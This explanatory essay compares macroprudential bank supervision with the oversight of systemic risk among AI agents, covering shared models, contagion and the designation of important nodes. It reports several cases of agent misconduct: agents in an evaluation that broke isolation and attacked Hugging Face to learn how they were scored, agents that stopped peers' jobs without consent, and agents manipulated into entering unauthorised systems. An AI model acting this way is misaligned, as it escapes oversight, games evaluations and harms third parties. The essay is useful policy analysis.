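# Macroprudential-style regulation of systemic risk in AI agent ecosystems

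## What macroprudential regulation is and what an AI agent ecosystem is

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working, not only to keep individual banks safe. Most large economies adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis. Some researchers and officials now want something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human approval of each step. They reason that many agents share the same models, providers and platforms, roughly as banks share markets and lenders, so one fault could hit many agents at once or spread from one to the next.

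### Safe banks and a safe banking system

A bank borrows money, much of it from depositors who can ask for it back at any time, and uses it to make loans and buy securities that pay out later. Its capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A supervisor is the public authority that checks whether the bank follows the rules and can order changes when it does not.

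Before 2008, supervisors mostly assessed banks one at a time. They checked whether each bank could survive a bad year and presumed that if every bank could, the system could too. This is the microprudential approach, and simple arithmetic shows where its presumption fails.

Suppose ten identical banks each own assets worth 100, with 50 in loans and 50 in the same kind of mortgage bond. Each has borrowed 90, has capital of 10, and follows a sensible rule that capital should equal 10% of assets. If the price of the bonds falls by 4%, every bank loses 2, which leaves capital of 8 against assets of 98, or about 8.2%. The prudent response is to sell 18 of bonds and repay 18 of debt, and a supervisor looking at one bank alone would approve. That bank would then have assets of 80 and capital of 8, which restores the 10% ratio.

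But the other nine banks are making the same calculation. Together the ten want to sell 180 of the 480 of bonds they hold, and buyers will take that much only at a lower price. Say the price drops by another 10% before anyone completes a sale. Each bank's bonds lose a further 4.8, leaving it with capital of 3.2 against assets of 93.2, about 3.4%. To return to 10% it would have to shrink to 32, which means selling about 61 of bonds, and it has only 43. If the price falls a further 7.5% while the bank tries to sell, its capital is gone. Each bank would then have lost 2 to the original shock and 8 to the rush to sell.

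Economists call this a fire sale. The figures are invented, but the outcome doesn't depend on any bank gambling, lying or breaking a rule. Any one of the ten banks would have survived if the others had not sold.

In 2003, the economist Claudio Borio set out how macroprudential supervision differs from microprudential supervision. A microprudential supervisor treats the fall in bond prices as an outside event. A macroprudential supervisor treats it as partly caused by the banks themselves, so it matters a great deal that all ten hold the same bond, which an examination of one bank would not consider. A microprudential supervisor sets requirements by starting from the risks of each bank and working up, while a macroprudential supervisor starts from the risk to the whole system and works down to what each bank should do about it. Microprudential rules are meant to protect a bank's depositors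 and investors, while macroprudential rules are meant to protect everyone who would lose income if the financial system seized up. Macroprudential rules address systemic risk, the risk that a shared shock or a spreading failure disables the system and not only one member.

The word "macroprudential" dates from the late 1970s, when it appeared in unpublished papers of the Bank of England and of the Cooke Committee, an international group of bank supervisors that later became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. For two decades few people outside that circle used it. In the early 2000s, after a long run of financial crises, most of them in emerging markets, officials at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank in Basel that serves central banks) began to promote the idea. In the 2008 crisis, banks that had met their capital requirements owned similar mortgage securities and depended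 on similar short-term lenders, and they tried to sell assets and hoard cash at the same time. Regulators had supervised them one by one and had not seen how much they had in common. Governments responded by adding system-wide aims to Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, and by setting up bodies such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States to monitor the whole financial system.

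The tools are a mixed collection, some of them older than the crisis, and economists have never agreed on which should come first. The main ones are:

- extra capital for the banks whose failure would do the most damage;
- countercyclical buffers, which are layers of capital that banks build up in good times and may run down in bad ones;
- liquidity requirements, meaning a stock of cash and easily sold assets to meet sudden withdrawals;
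- caps on borrowing, whether by a bank relative to its capital or by a household relative to the price of its home;
- reports to supervisors on who owes what to whom;
- stress tests, which check whether banks would withstand a severe but plausible scenario;
- central counterparties, clearing houses that become buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer;
- circuit breakers, automatic pauses or slowdowns that start when activity crosses a set limit.

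### Agents and what links them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by this loop. A language model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. If the same model has a goal and can run programs and see the results, it can try one approach, find that it failed and try another.

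Two layers of software around the model make this possible. The harness runs the loop by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back in. It can also hold an action until a person approves it, and how often it does so largely determines how autonomous the agent is. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to other services. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have such loops, as Reid and colleagues point out, but each does one job. The newer agents run on language models that can attempt almost any task on a computer, from fixing code to ordering goods.

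These parts can come from different sources. An insurer's claims agent and a retailer's purchasing agent may have different harnesses and tools and never communicate, yet still run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many different agents are built. That shared model is a common exposure because one fault in it reaches both agents. A cloud provider, payment service or data source that both rely on is also a common exposure.

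Agents can also be linked directly, as when one hands a task to another, buys from it, or reads a file that the other has edited. A mistake or a malicious instruction can spread through the same links. The spread of failure through direct links is called contagion. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents, run by different owners, and the models, platforms, protocols and services they share. Its members can be connected even if they communicate little, just as the ten banks in the fire sale were connected through the bond although they had not lent to each other.

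What anyone can do about a direct link depends on who governs the agents at either end of it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum of common governance that one can count on between agents that interact:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent. An insurer that builds a chain of agents to process claims can inspect, change or stop any of them.
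- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules they have agreed. Each can now reach only its own agents, and the owners' interests may pull apart.
- **Open environments.** Agents run for long periods on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Whatever order there is comes from many separate actors, and failures appear at the scale of the population.

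As a deployment moves further from the first tier, the organisation that owns the agent holds fewer of the useful controls. Reid and colleagues don't recommend policy, but their approach is close to a macroprudential supervisor's. They try to identify who can act on each risk, and they report that for some risks no existing actor can.

One limitation of the tiers for the comparison with banking is that they classify agents by how they interact, while agents can have a common exposure without interacting. For example, a bank that keeps all its agents behind its own firewall has full control over them and belongs in the first tier. But if its model provider fails, its agents stop, as do those of every other customer without a substitute ready.

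### How far deployment has gone

Some of the more detailed figures on agents come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the fourth in a series of surveys asking firms about AI. It is a joint project with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a trade press account of the results, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on agents.

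Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Also, 80% used agents to support decisions that people make. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement.

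The percentages add up to well over 100 because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The headline figure of 80% is generous because it includes agents that only draft recommendations for a person to accept or reject. If an agent is defined as something that acts without approval of each step, these are agents only in a weak sense. The share of firms whose agents take actions themselves is at least 46%, but the exact figure can't be worked out from these percentages because the categories overlap.

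The most common agents in the survey write code or help with office work. This fits an observation by Reid and colleagues that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors are found quickly. Agents communicated automatically with customers at 16% of firms, or 34% when DIGIT included planned deployments. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the figure was no higher than 9%, even including plans for the coming year. The survey therefore gives little evidence that AI agents are already trading against one another across British banks, and an argument for applying banking rules to agents because they may soon cause a fire sale would need other evidence.

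Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships of that type. Some of the change since 2024 may reflect who answered, since the regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between surveys. The 2026 concentration figures do not rely on that comparison. They show that common exposure is well established, at least in this industry, even though autonomy is still rare.

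A month later the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the British financial system, took up the subject in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The report notes that recent incidents have shown that individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics" are hard to control, and that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections across the financial system.

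This concerns one closely supervised industry in one country, and banks have more reason than most firms to go slowly. The survey does not cover agents that write software, buy goods or run infrastructure outside banking.

### What rules for single firms look like

Most of the guidance that financial firms have received on AI is microprudential in form. A good example comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) records that on 10 June 2026 the FSB began consulting on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The final version of these voluntary practices, published on 15 October, added material on agents and outside suppliers.

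DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes four steps on how a firm governs itself. Senior leaders should oversee AI, and the firm should set clear lines of responsibility, include AI in its existing risk management, and regularly revise these arrangements as the technology changes. The other eight steps cover an AI system's life cycle. The firm should assess the risks before deployment and during use, choose technology that suits the purpose, look after its data, understand how the system reaches its outputs, test and monitor performance, keep human supervision in proportion to the system's autonomy, protect the system against cyberattack, and manage its dependence on outside providers.

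This advice is useful, as one of the FSB's case studies shows. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An insurer that tests its agents can find such problems before its customers do, without involving a supervisor of the whole system.

The FSB (2026) addressed the June draft to boards and senior management, and added that at the level of the financial system "responsible AI adoption reduces risks to financial stability." That is probably right to the extent that a firm with well-tested agents is less likely to start trouble, but firms that each act responsibly can still end up in a fire sale together, as the ten banks did.

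The practice on outside providers comes closest to addressing the system-wide problem, since it calls for firms to consider concentration in the supply chain and plan for business continuity. A bank can work out from its own records how much it relies on a particular model provider, but not how many other banks rely on the same one or whether their continuity plans all use the same backup. If they do, an outage at the first provider would send every bank to the backup at once and might overload it, even if each bank's plan was sound on its own. Much of the information needed to check this may already exist, because the practices also call for each firm to document its use of AI, but it is scattered across firms, and none of the twelve practices makes anyone responsible for combining it.

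## The argument for supervising the whole population of agents

The case for giving someone that job rests on four premises:

1. Agents that share a foundation model fail together, so adding agents does not spread the risk.
2. Interaction between agents creates harm that tests of each agent alone do not show.
3. Firms that deploy agents do not bear all the harm they pass on, so they protect too little.
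4. A body that sees across firms can reduce this harm at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all four premises. Someone could agree that a shared model is dangerous and still think that each firm has enough reason to guard against it, or that a supervisor would do no better. Their support is uneven. Premise 1 follows largely from arithmetic if failures are correlated. Some experiments support premise 2 and economic theory supports premise 3, but premise 4 so far has little support beyond the experience of bank supervisors.

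### Agents that share a model can fail together

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, so an average of 10 fail each day. If the failures are independent, fewer than 20 agents fail on almost any day. The share that fails typically differs from its 1% average by about 0.3 percentage points (one standard deviation).

If the correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.2, the average is still 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.5% of the agents. (A correlation of 0 means that one agent's failure doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means that they always fail on the same days.) This correlation could arise if five or six agents failed on each of 99 days and about 450 failed on the next. An owner who watched the agents for a month could see only the days with five or six failures, and might well think these agents safer than the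 independent ones.

Adding agents reduces the variation in the share that fails, but correlation between failures limits the reduction. If n agents each fail with probability p and have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the failing share is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not change. With p = 1%, going from a thousand agents to a million cuts the standard deviation from 0.3% to 0.01% if failures are independent, but only from 4.46% to 4.45% if the correlation is 0.2.

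Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, prove a corresponding result about the severity of harm in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their second chapter, each agent in a fleet suffers its own harm, averaging 0.15, and a common shock adds 1 to every agent's harm 3% of the time. The shock could be a faulty update to the shared model or a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions. The expected harm per agent is 0.18. They measure risk by expected shortfall, here the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes. In a very large fleet, the agents' own harms average out to 0.15, but the shock is present in three-fifths of the worst cases and adds 0.6. Expected shortfall therefore settles at 0.75, more than four times the expected harm, and enlarging the fleet doesn't reduce it further. Without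 the shock, it would fall to 0.15.

These parameters are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose them to show the structure, and they describe fitting the model to real deployments as an open problem.

One objection is that both calculations take the correlation as given. Two agents on the same model may have different instructions, tools and data, so most of their mistakes may be unrelated. The correlation has to be measured, and there are few measurements of it.

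*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents in groups of nine each sent a request to a resource, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number in their prompts, and in others each saw a different one. With the model Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. With Gemini the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. Yet across all the groups, Sol agents sent almost the same share of requests to the resource labelled A under both arrangements, 74% and 73%. Examining the agents one at a time would therefore have missed the difference between the arrangements, which was how often agents in the same group made the same choice.

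The experiment supports both sides of the argument. Identical agents with identical information made the same mistake, and adding a random number to the prompt was a very easy way to make them choose differently without replacing the shared model. However, agents running on a third model, Haiku, chose A whatever number they saw, and a random number would not help if the provider went offline.

Nagaraj and Lee warn that agents on entirely different models may still move together if they defer to one another under stress, so diversity, the usual remedy for a common exposure, may not be enough. In their model, each agent adds to its own harm a fraction of the average harm among its peers. If that fraction is always one half, average harm doubles, and so does the effect of any common shock. A constant fraction creates no tail risk by itself, though, because each agent's own bad luck still averages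 out across the population.

The result changes if the fraction rises when conditions are bad. If it is 0.1 normally and 0.6 in the 3% of cases when the fleet is under stress, average harm is 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress. The increase affects all the agents at once, even though no two share a model, a prompt or a tool. Expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with an overall average of 0.173.

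The idea that real agents become more deferential under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took the place of people in a classic test of herding. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. That is reassuring, but models explicitly instructed to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. No experiment has yet tested whether agents follow the crowd more under stress.

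### Interaction can cause harm that separate tests miss

Contagion depends on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises. If an agent has 8 contacts and a 10% chance of passing the problem to each, the ratio is 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, they compromise 0.64 more, and the outbreak dies out after about five agents. If the chance is 15%, the ratio is 1.2 and each round tends to be larger than the one before. The outbreak may still die out if the first few agents happen to pass nothing on, but it may also take off. In the random network that Nagaraj and Lee analyse, an outbreak that takes off at this ratio reaches about 31% of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, a rise in the chance of transmission from 10% to 15% can therefore turn an incident involving about five agents into one involving about 3,100.

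A test of one agent can't reveal this ratio, because it depends on how many others the agent can reach and how they react. Even a test of the connections between agents may miss some of them, because a compromised agent can spread trouble either through a technical weakness, such as a shared password, or by persuading another agent to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee show that a fleet with a technical branching ratio of 0.8, which appears safe because it is below 1, reaches 1.2 if persuasion adds 0.4. The addition is valid only if a persuaded agent can then spread the trouble by both routes. If it can only pass on the persuasion, neither route is strong enough on its own to sustain the outbreak, and it dies out.

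In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models, and chose tasks that the models could manage for a single user. In every setting, the users competed for something scarce, and the teams produced worse results for the group than the single agent did.

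In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the completed work, as a share of the best achievable:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
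| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%, a problem also familiar from human committees. Agents on some other models went to the opposite extreme and stopped or shrank their peers' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those interventions often coincided with a better total score, though the owners of the affected jobs presumably didn't benefit.

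The clinic setting shows that success can depend heavily on where information is held. Urgent patients, each with an agent, needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and a run counted as a success for a patient only if the agents also found a new slot for whoever was displaced. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the success rate fell to 56.9% for the teams but only to 92.6% for the coordinator.

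These failures were fairly easy to repair. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on what they learned from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the computing setting, adding a team leader helped at every size. If a few sentences of instruction can close the gap, setting up a new public authority to do it looks expensive by comparison.

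But the researchers could instruct every agent in the experiment. A company can do the same with its own agents, and a booking platform could require agents to follow its instructions as a condition of entry, so in many settings the platform may be the only supervisor needed. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, nobody can instruct every agent. The fixes also differed between settings, so someone has to notice a failure before knowing which instructions to give.

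*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by staff at the bank Santander, makes a more theoretical argument. It constructs a case in which every lending agent passes its own check but the combined results break a rule. Suppose two applicants both deserve a credit score of 680 and the cut-off is 650. One has a long credit history, so a cautious agent deducts 10 points for uncertainty and approves the loan. The other has a short history, so the agent deducts 50 and refuses. The agent still passes its check, which tests only whether it treats equal adjusted scores equally. If one group tends to have short histories, its members get fewer loans even though they are just as creditworthy.

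de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result deliberately modest, and it is weaker support for premise 2 than it first appears. The agents in the example need not interact. A single agent handling every application would produce the same disparity, so what the case really shows is that a check on individual decisions can overlook a pattern in the total.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

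One of the agents handed out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This was partly because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. Testing an agent in isolation wouldn't reveal this behaviour, because the agent would have no group to help.

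The incident is imperfect evidence for supervision across firms, because all the agents were OpenAI's and better isolation by OpenAI might have prevented it. However, Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI isolated its agents.

### Firms bear only part of the harm they cause

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Suppose a firm could restrict what its agents are able to do, at a cost of £60,000 a year. The restriction would save the firm £40,000 in expected losses and save other firms £100,000. Together the firms would be £80,000 better off, but the firm paying for the restriction would be £20,000 worse off, so it has no financial reason to go ahead. Even a careful, well-managed firm may therefore decide against it.

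In their fifth chapter, Nagaraj and Lee derive a result of this kind for cyberattacks on agents. When contagion connects firms and each decides for itself, they all spend too little on prevention. Prevention here means removing or restricting an agent's capacity for damage before anything happens. Each firm's shortfall is proportional to its systemic reach, the extent to which its trouble spreads to others, so the firms whose protection matters most to everyone else fall furthest short.

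Attackers add to the problem because an attack on a popular model may cost no more to develop when 10,000 agents use the model than when 100 do, but the attacker stands to gain more. Each firm that adopts the model makes it a slightly more attractive target, and the other users bear most of the extra risk. The direction of these effects follows from standard economics, but their size among real firms is unknown, and small effects might not be worth regulating.

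Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues reach the same problem from a different starting point. They wrote for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, begin with five known sources of systemic risk and ask which features of AI could aggravate them. The sources are:

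- liquidity mismatch, which means promising cash on demand while holding assets that take time to sell;
- common exposures;
- interconnectedness;
- lack of substitutability, when nobody can quickly replace a failed provider;
- leverage, or investing with borrowed money.

They list eleven features of AI in order of importance. The first is that AI systems are difficult to monitor, both for the firms that use them and for the authorities. The second is concentration, since a small number of providers can become single points of failure and link their customers to one another. The third is uniformity, because firms with similar models may acquire similar exposures and react to news in the same way. The fourth is overreliance, since people are tempted to take more risk and check less when a system performs well in good times. The fifth is speed, which can make a downturn reinforce itself faster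 than anyone can stop it. Lower on the list is the risk that users who discover a flaw in a system they don't understand will all abandon it at once, much as depositors run from a bank.

Most of these are old problems that AI could make larger. Cecchetti and colleagues trace them to market failures. High fixed costs and network effects favour a few large providers, the parties to a deal don't have the same information, and people have limited ability to judge what they are buying. One of the remedies they propose is "skin in the game", meaning rules that make AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk.

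Given that proposal, one could accept premise 3 and still reject the conclusion. If the problem is that firms don't pay for the harm they pass on, the law could make them pay. A firm that expected to compensate its neighbours for £100,000 of losses would pay £60,000 for the restriction without a supervisor telling it to.

Liability would help, but it works best when one identifiable party injures another and can afford the damages. A court would have to establish which agent started a chain of actions, on whose behalf, and with what authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee regards accountability, liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved. And if one faulty update stopped the agents of a thousand firms, the losses could exceed everything the provider owns, and the provider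 would have little financial reason to prevent the part it could never pay.

### Whether a supervisor could do better

A body that collected information from many firms could at least estimate the correlation between failures and how many agents a compromised one could reach. Interpreting the figures would be harder because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, a hidden common fault, contagion, and agents responding to one another can all produce the same pattern in the totals. The cause matters because diversity might fix a common fault but do nothing about agents that defer to one another. To tell the causes apart, someone would have to vary the arrangements deliberately, for example by changing which agents can contact which, and observe the effects.

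Their model also gives an idea of what a supervisor might achieve. At a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 5% of the fleet. The protection disappears if an attacker starts in all 16 groups at once, and it may also fail if the groups have separate systems but their agents can message each other. Nagaraj and Lee find separation a rather weak control against deference under stress. It works only if the groups face separate stresses, and a market panic would reach all of them.

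The other half of premise 4 concerns the drawbacks of diversity. Suppose the best model fails 1% of the time and the second best 3%. Moving half of the 1,000 agents to the second model would roughly halve the number that a fault in the best one could reach, but it would also double the average number of failures, from 10 a day to 20. The change is worthwhile if 450 simultaneous failures do far more than twice the damage of 225, as they might if the agents ran payments, but probably not if the agents draft marketing emails. A supervisor that required diversity everywhere would make many services worse to protect a few.

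According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important financial functions was still limited. The committee expects trouble if their use becomes widespread, because autonomous systems could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond to a shortage of cash, even if each system did exactly what its owner intended. In its 2026 response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

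Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also gives sceptics some support. Gong argues that agents' effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. Gong considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible arrangement in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or carrying out narrow tasks inside a human decision process. If that is right, a person will usually have a chance to catch a shared error before it causes harm, and a new supervisor would add little for now.

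This is a good reason not to impose costly rules on financial agents today, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Human approval protects the system only if people reject bad recommendations, and Cecchetti and colleagues worry that people will rely on AI too much to do so. An outage at a shared provider can affect its customers even if their agents have no autonomy, and the Hugging Face attack took place outside the financial system, so the committee's judgement doesn't cover it. Supervisors also need to prepare in advance, because they can't assemble a record of who depends on whom in the middle of a failure.

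A sceptic can therefore accept the first three premises and still reject supervision, because the fourth depends on whether particular tools work for agents and what burdens they impose. The following sections examine those tools, starting with ways to decide which systems are important enough to need special attention.

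## Deciding which systems are systemically important

A supervisor can't watch every agent, model and platform closely, and most don't need close supervision. If a small firm's scheduling agent fails, for example, the firm rearranges a few meetings. A systemically important node is a provider, model, platform or agent whose failure would badly damage the rest of the ecosystem. Designation is the official decision that a node is systemically important and must meet extra requirements.

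Financial regulators designate systemically important firms in two ways. They use a formula for the world's largest banks. American regulators decide case by case for other large financial firms, and they have had much more trouble keeping those designations in place.

### How regulators score banks

Each November the FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks. The formula behind it, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), gives equal weight to five categories:

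- size, meaning roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised;
- interconnectedness, which covers what the bank and other financial institutions owe each other, and the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, or how hard the bank would be to replace in payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading;
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value, since these take time to unwind;
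- cross-border activity, meaning claims and debts outside the bank's home country.

The committee divides each figure by the total for a sample that includes the 75 largest banks in the world. It expresses the result in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a bank with 3% of all exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. If the sample consisted of 75 identical banks, each would score about 133.

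The cut-off score is 130. Above it, the committee sorts banks into buckets 100 points wide, so a bank with a score of 250 falls into the second. Banks in the first bucket need extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted assets, meaning assets adjusted for how risky they are. The surcharge is 1.5% in the second bucket, 2% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and 3.5% in the fifth. The latest list has 29 banks, according to the Chinese news report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026). Sixteen are in the first bucket, seven in the second, five in the third and one, JPMorgan Chase, in the fourth. The fifth is empty, and its higher surcharge gives JPMorgan a reason to keep its score below that level.

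The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. Supervisors may use their judgement to adjust it, but only in exceptional cases and for reasons related to the damage a failure would do.

An old objection to lists of systemically important banks is that investors can learn from them which banks the government would have to rescue. Investors who expect a rescue lend to the bank at low interest rates and stop asking what it does with the money, so it can take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. The Basel Committee accepts that investors have this expectation and intends the capital surcharge on listed banks, along with plans for closing a failed bank in an orderly way, to counteract it. On this view, investors already knew which banks were too big to fail,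 and the mistake would be to publish a list without a surcharge.

### How the United States designates other firms

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. To do so, two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary as chair, must agree that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability (FSOC, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, 2026).

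The council used this power on four firms: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court overturned its designation. This was partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, as its own guidance required, and partly because it had not considered what designation would cost the company. The council had mostly assessed how much damage MetLife's failure would do, as the Basel approach does. By the end of 2018, the council had also removed the other three firms' designations.

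Since then the test has changed with the government. Guidance from 2019 made designation a last resort. The council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market, and would designate a company only after weighing costs against benefits and estimating the likelihood of distress. In 2023 the council dropped these conditions. In March 2026 it proposed to restore them, in line with the MetLife ruling, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out. Under the proposal, a threat would also have to be one that could severely damage the broader economy, whereas the 2023 test was whether it could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity. Public Citizen and two other campaign groups object in their *Comment to FSOC* that dangerous firms would become harder to designate. The proposal was not among the matters the council voted on at its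 29 September meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

It is not clear how much the wording of designation rules matters. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The committee in charge of designations was supposed to meet every quarter, but it never met during that period because the council had not selected any company to examine, even in the eight months after it made designation easier.

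A law for AI would have to settle the question the MetLife case raised, which is whether a regulator must consider how likely failure is before it designates a company as systemically important. If it must, a provider can point out that its model has never failed on a large scale, and the regulator will struggle to answer because few models have been in use long enough to have a useful record. The Basel approach leaves likelihood out, which gives providers no credit for good engineering but looks more workable for a new technology. It would need a clear basis in statute, and Dodd-Frank wouldn't supply one because the council's power covers only companies that mainly engage in financial activities.

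### What to designate in an agent ecosystem

The Basel Committee scores a whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries, and applies the surcharge to the group. The closest equivalent in an agent ecosystem is the developer of a foundation model. A large developer scores high on size and cross-border reach, and it has managers to whom a regulator can give orders.

But a developer and its models can fail separately. A developer may sell several models, and a fault in one may not affect the others. If a developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, goes bankrupt, customers may hardly notice, while a security flaw in the model would still affect all of them. The model is therefore the better unit for measuring a common exposure, but it is a poor legal unit because developers replace models often and a regulator can't impose a duty on a model.

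Large cloud providers score high on all five criteria. They are big, connect many firms, and operate in many countries, and customers can't leave quickly because their software is built around one provider's services. An agent platform, where firms build agents or where agents meet to trade, would be smaller but highly interconnected. How easily anyone could replace it depends on whether agents can take their records and reputations elsewhere.

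A protocol for identity or payments is a set of shared rules, such as how an agent proves whom it works for. It may have no revenue and no owner, so it would score almost nothing on size, yet every transaction between two agents may depend on it. Replacing it is slow because both sides of a transaction have to switch together. A regulator would have to designate whoever runs the registry or payment network behind the protocol, but nobody would be responsible for a flaw in the rules themselves.

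A single agent can also become important, like the one that handed out assignments in the Hugging Face attack. Such an agent scores high on interconnectedness but on few other criteria. Its owner can start another copy, and its central position may last only a few days, so it would stay on an annual list long after it had gone. A limit on how many other agents an agent may contact would work better here.

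Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give a further reason not to look for one perfect unit. They describe a supply chain in which developers build a model, deployers adapt it and users put it to work. Developers know the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Users know their own purposes and may never hear of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one of them makes it liable for things it neither knows nor controls. (Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and AI, funded the research.)

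A sensible procedure would be for the supervisor to first find the function that other systems can't do without, and then divide the duties among the firms that can carry them out. If the function is checking the identity of agents before they pay each other, the operator of the identity registry would maintain a backup, and the platforms that use the registry would test whether they can switch to it.

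### Scoring three invented nodes

One node in an agent ecosystem might be a popular foundation model that many companies use but could replace with a rival within hours. Another might be a small registry that confirms which company each agent works for, which much of the agent economy has no other way to check. A third might be a huge fleet of agents that work inside one company and exchange almost nothing with the outside.

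The Basel categories need new definitions for AI agent ecosystems. In this section, size is a node's share of all agent actions, and interconnectedness is its share of links between systems with different owners. Substitutability is its share of the work that nobody else could take over within a day, so a high score means the node is hard to replace. Complexity is its share of the hours engineers would need to restore everything, and cross-border reach is its share of actions that affect another country. The figures below are invented and are given in basis points.

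| Category | Popular model | Identity registry | Isolated fleet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Size | 2,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
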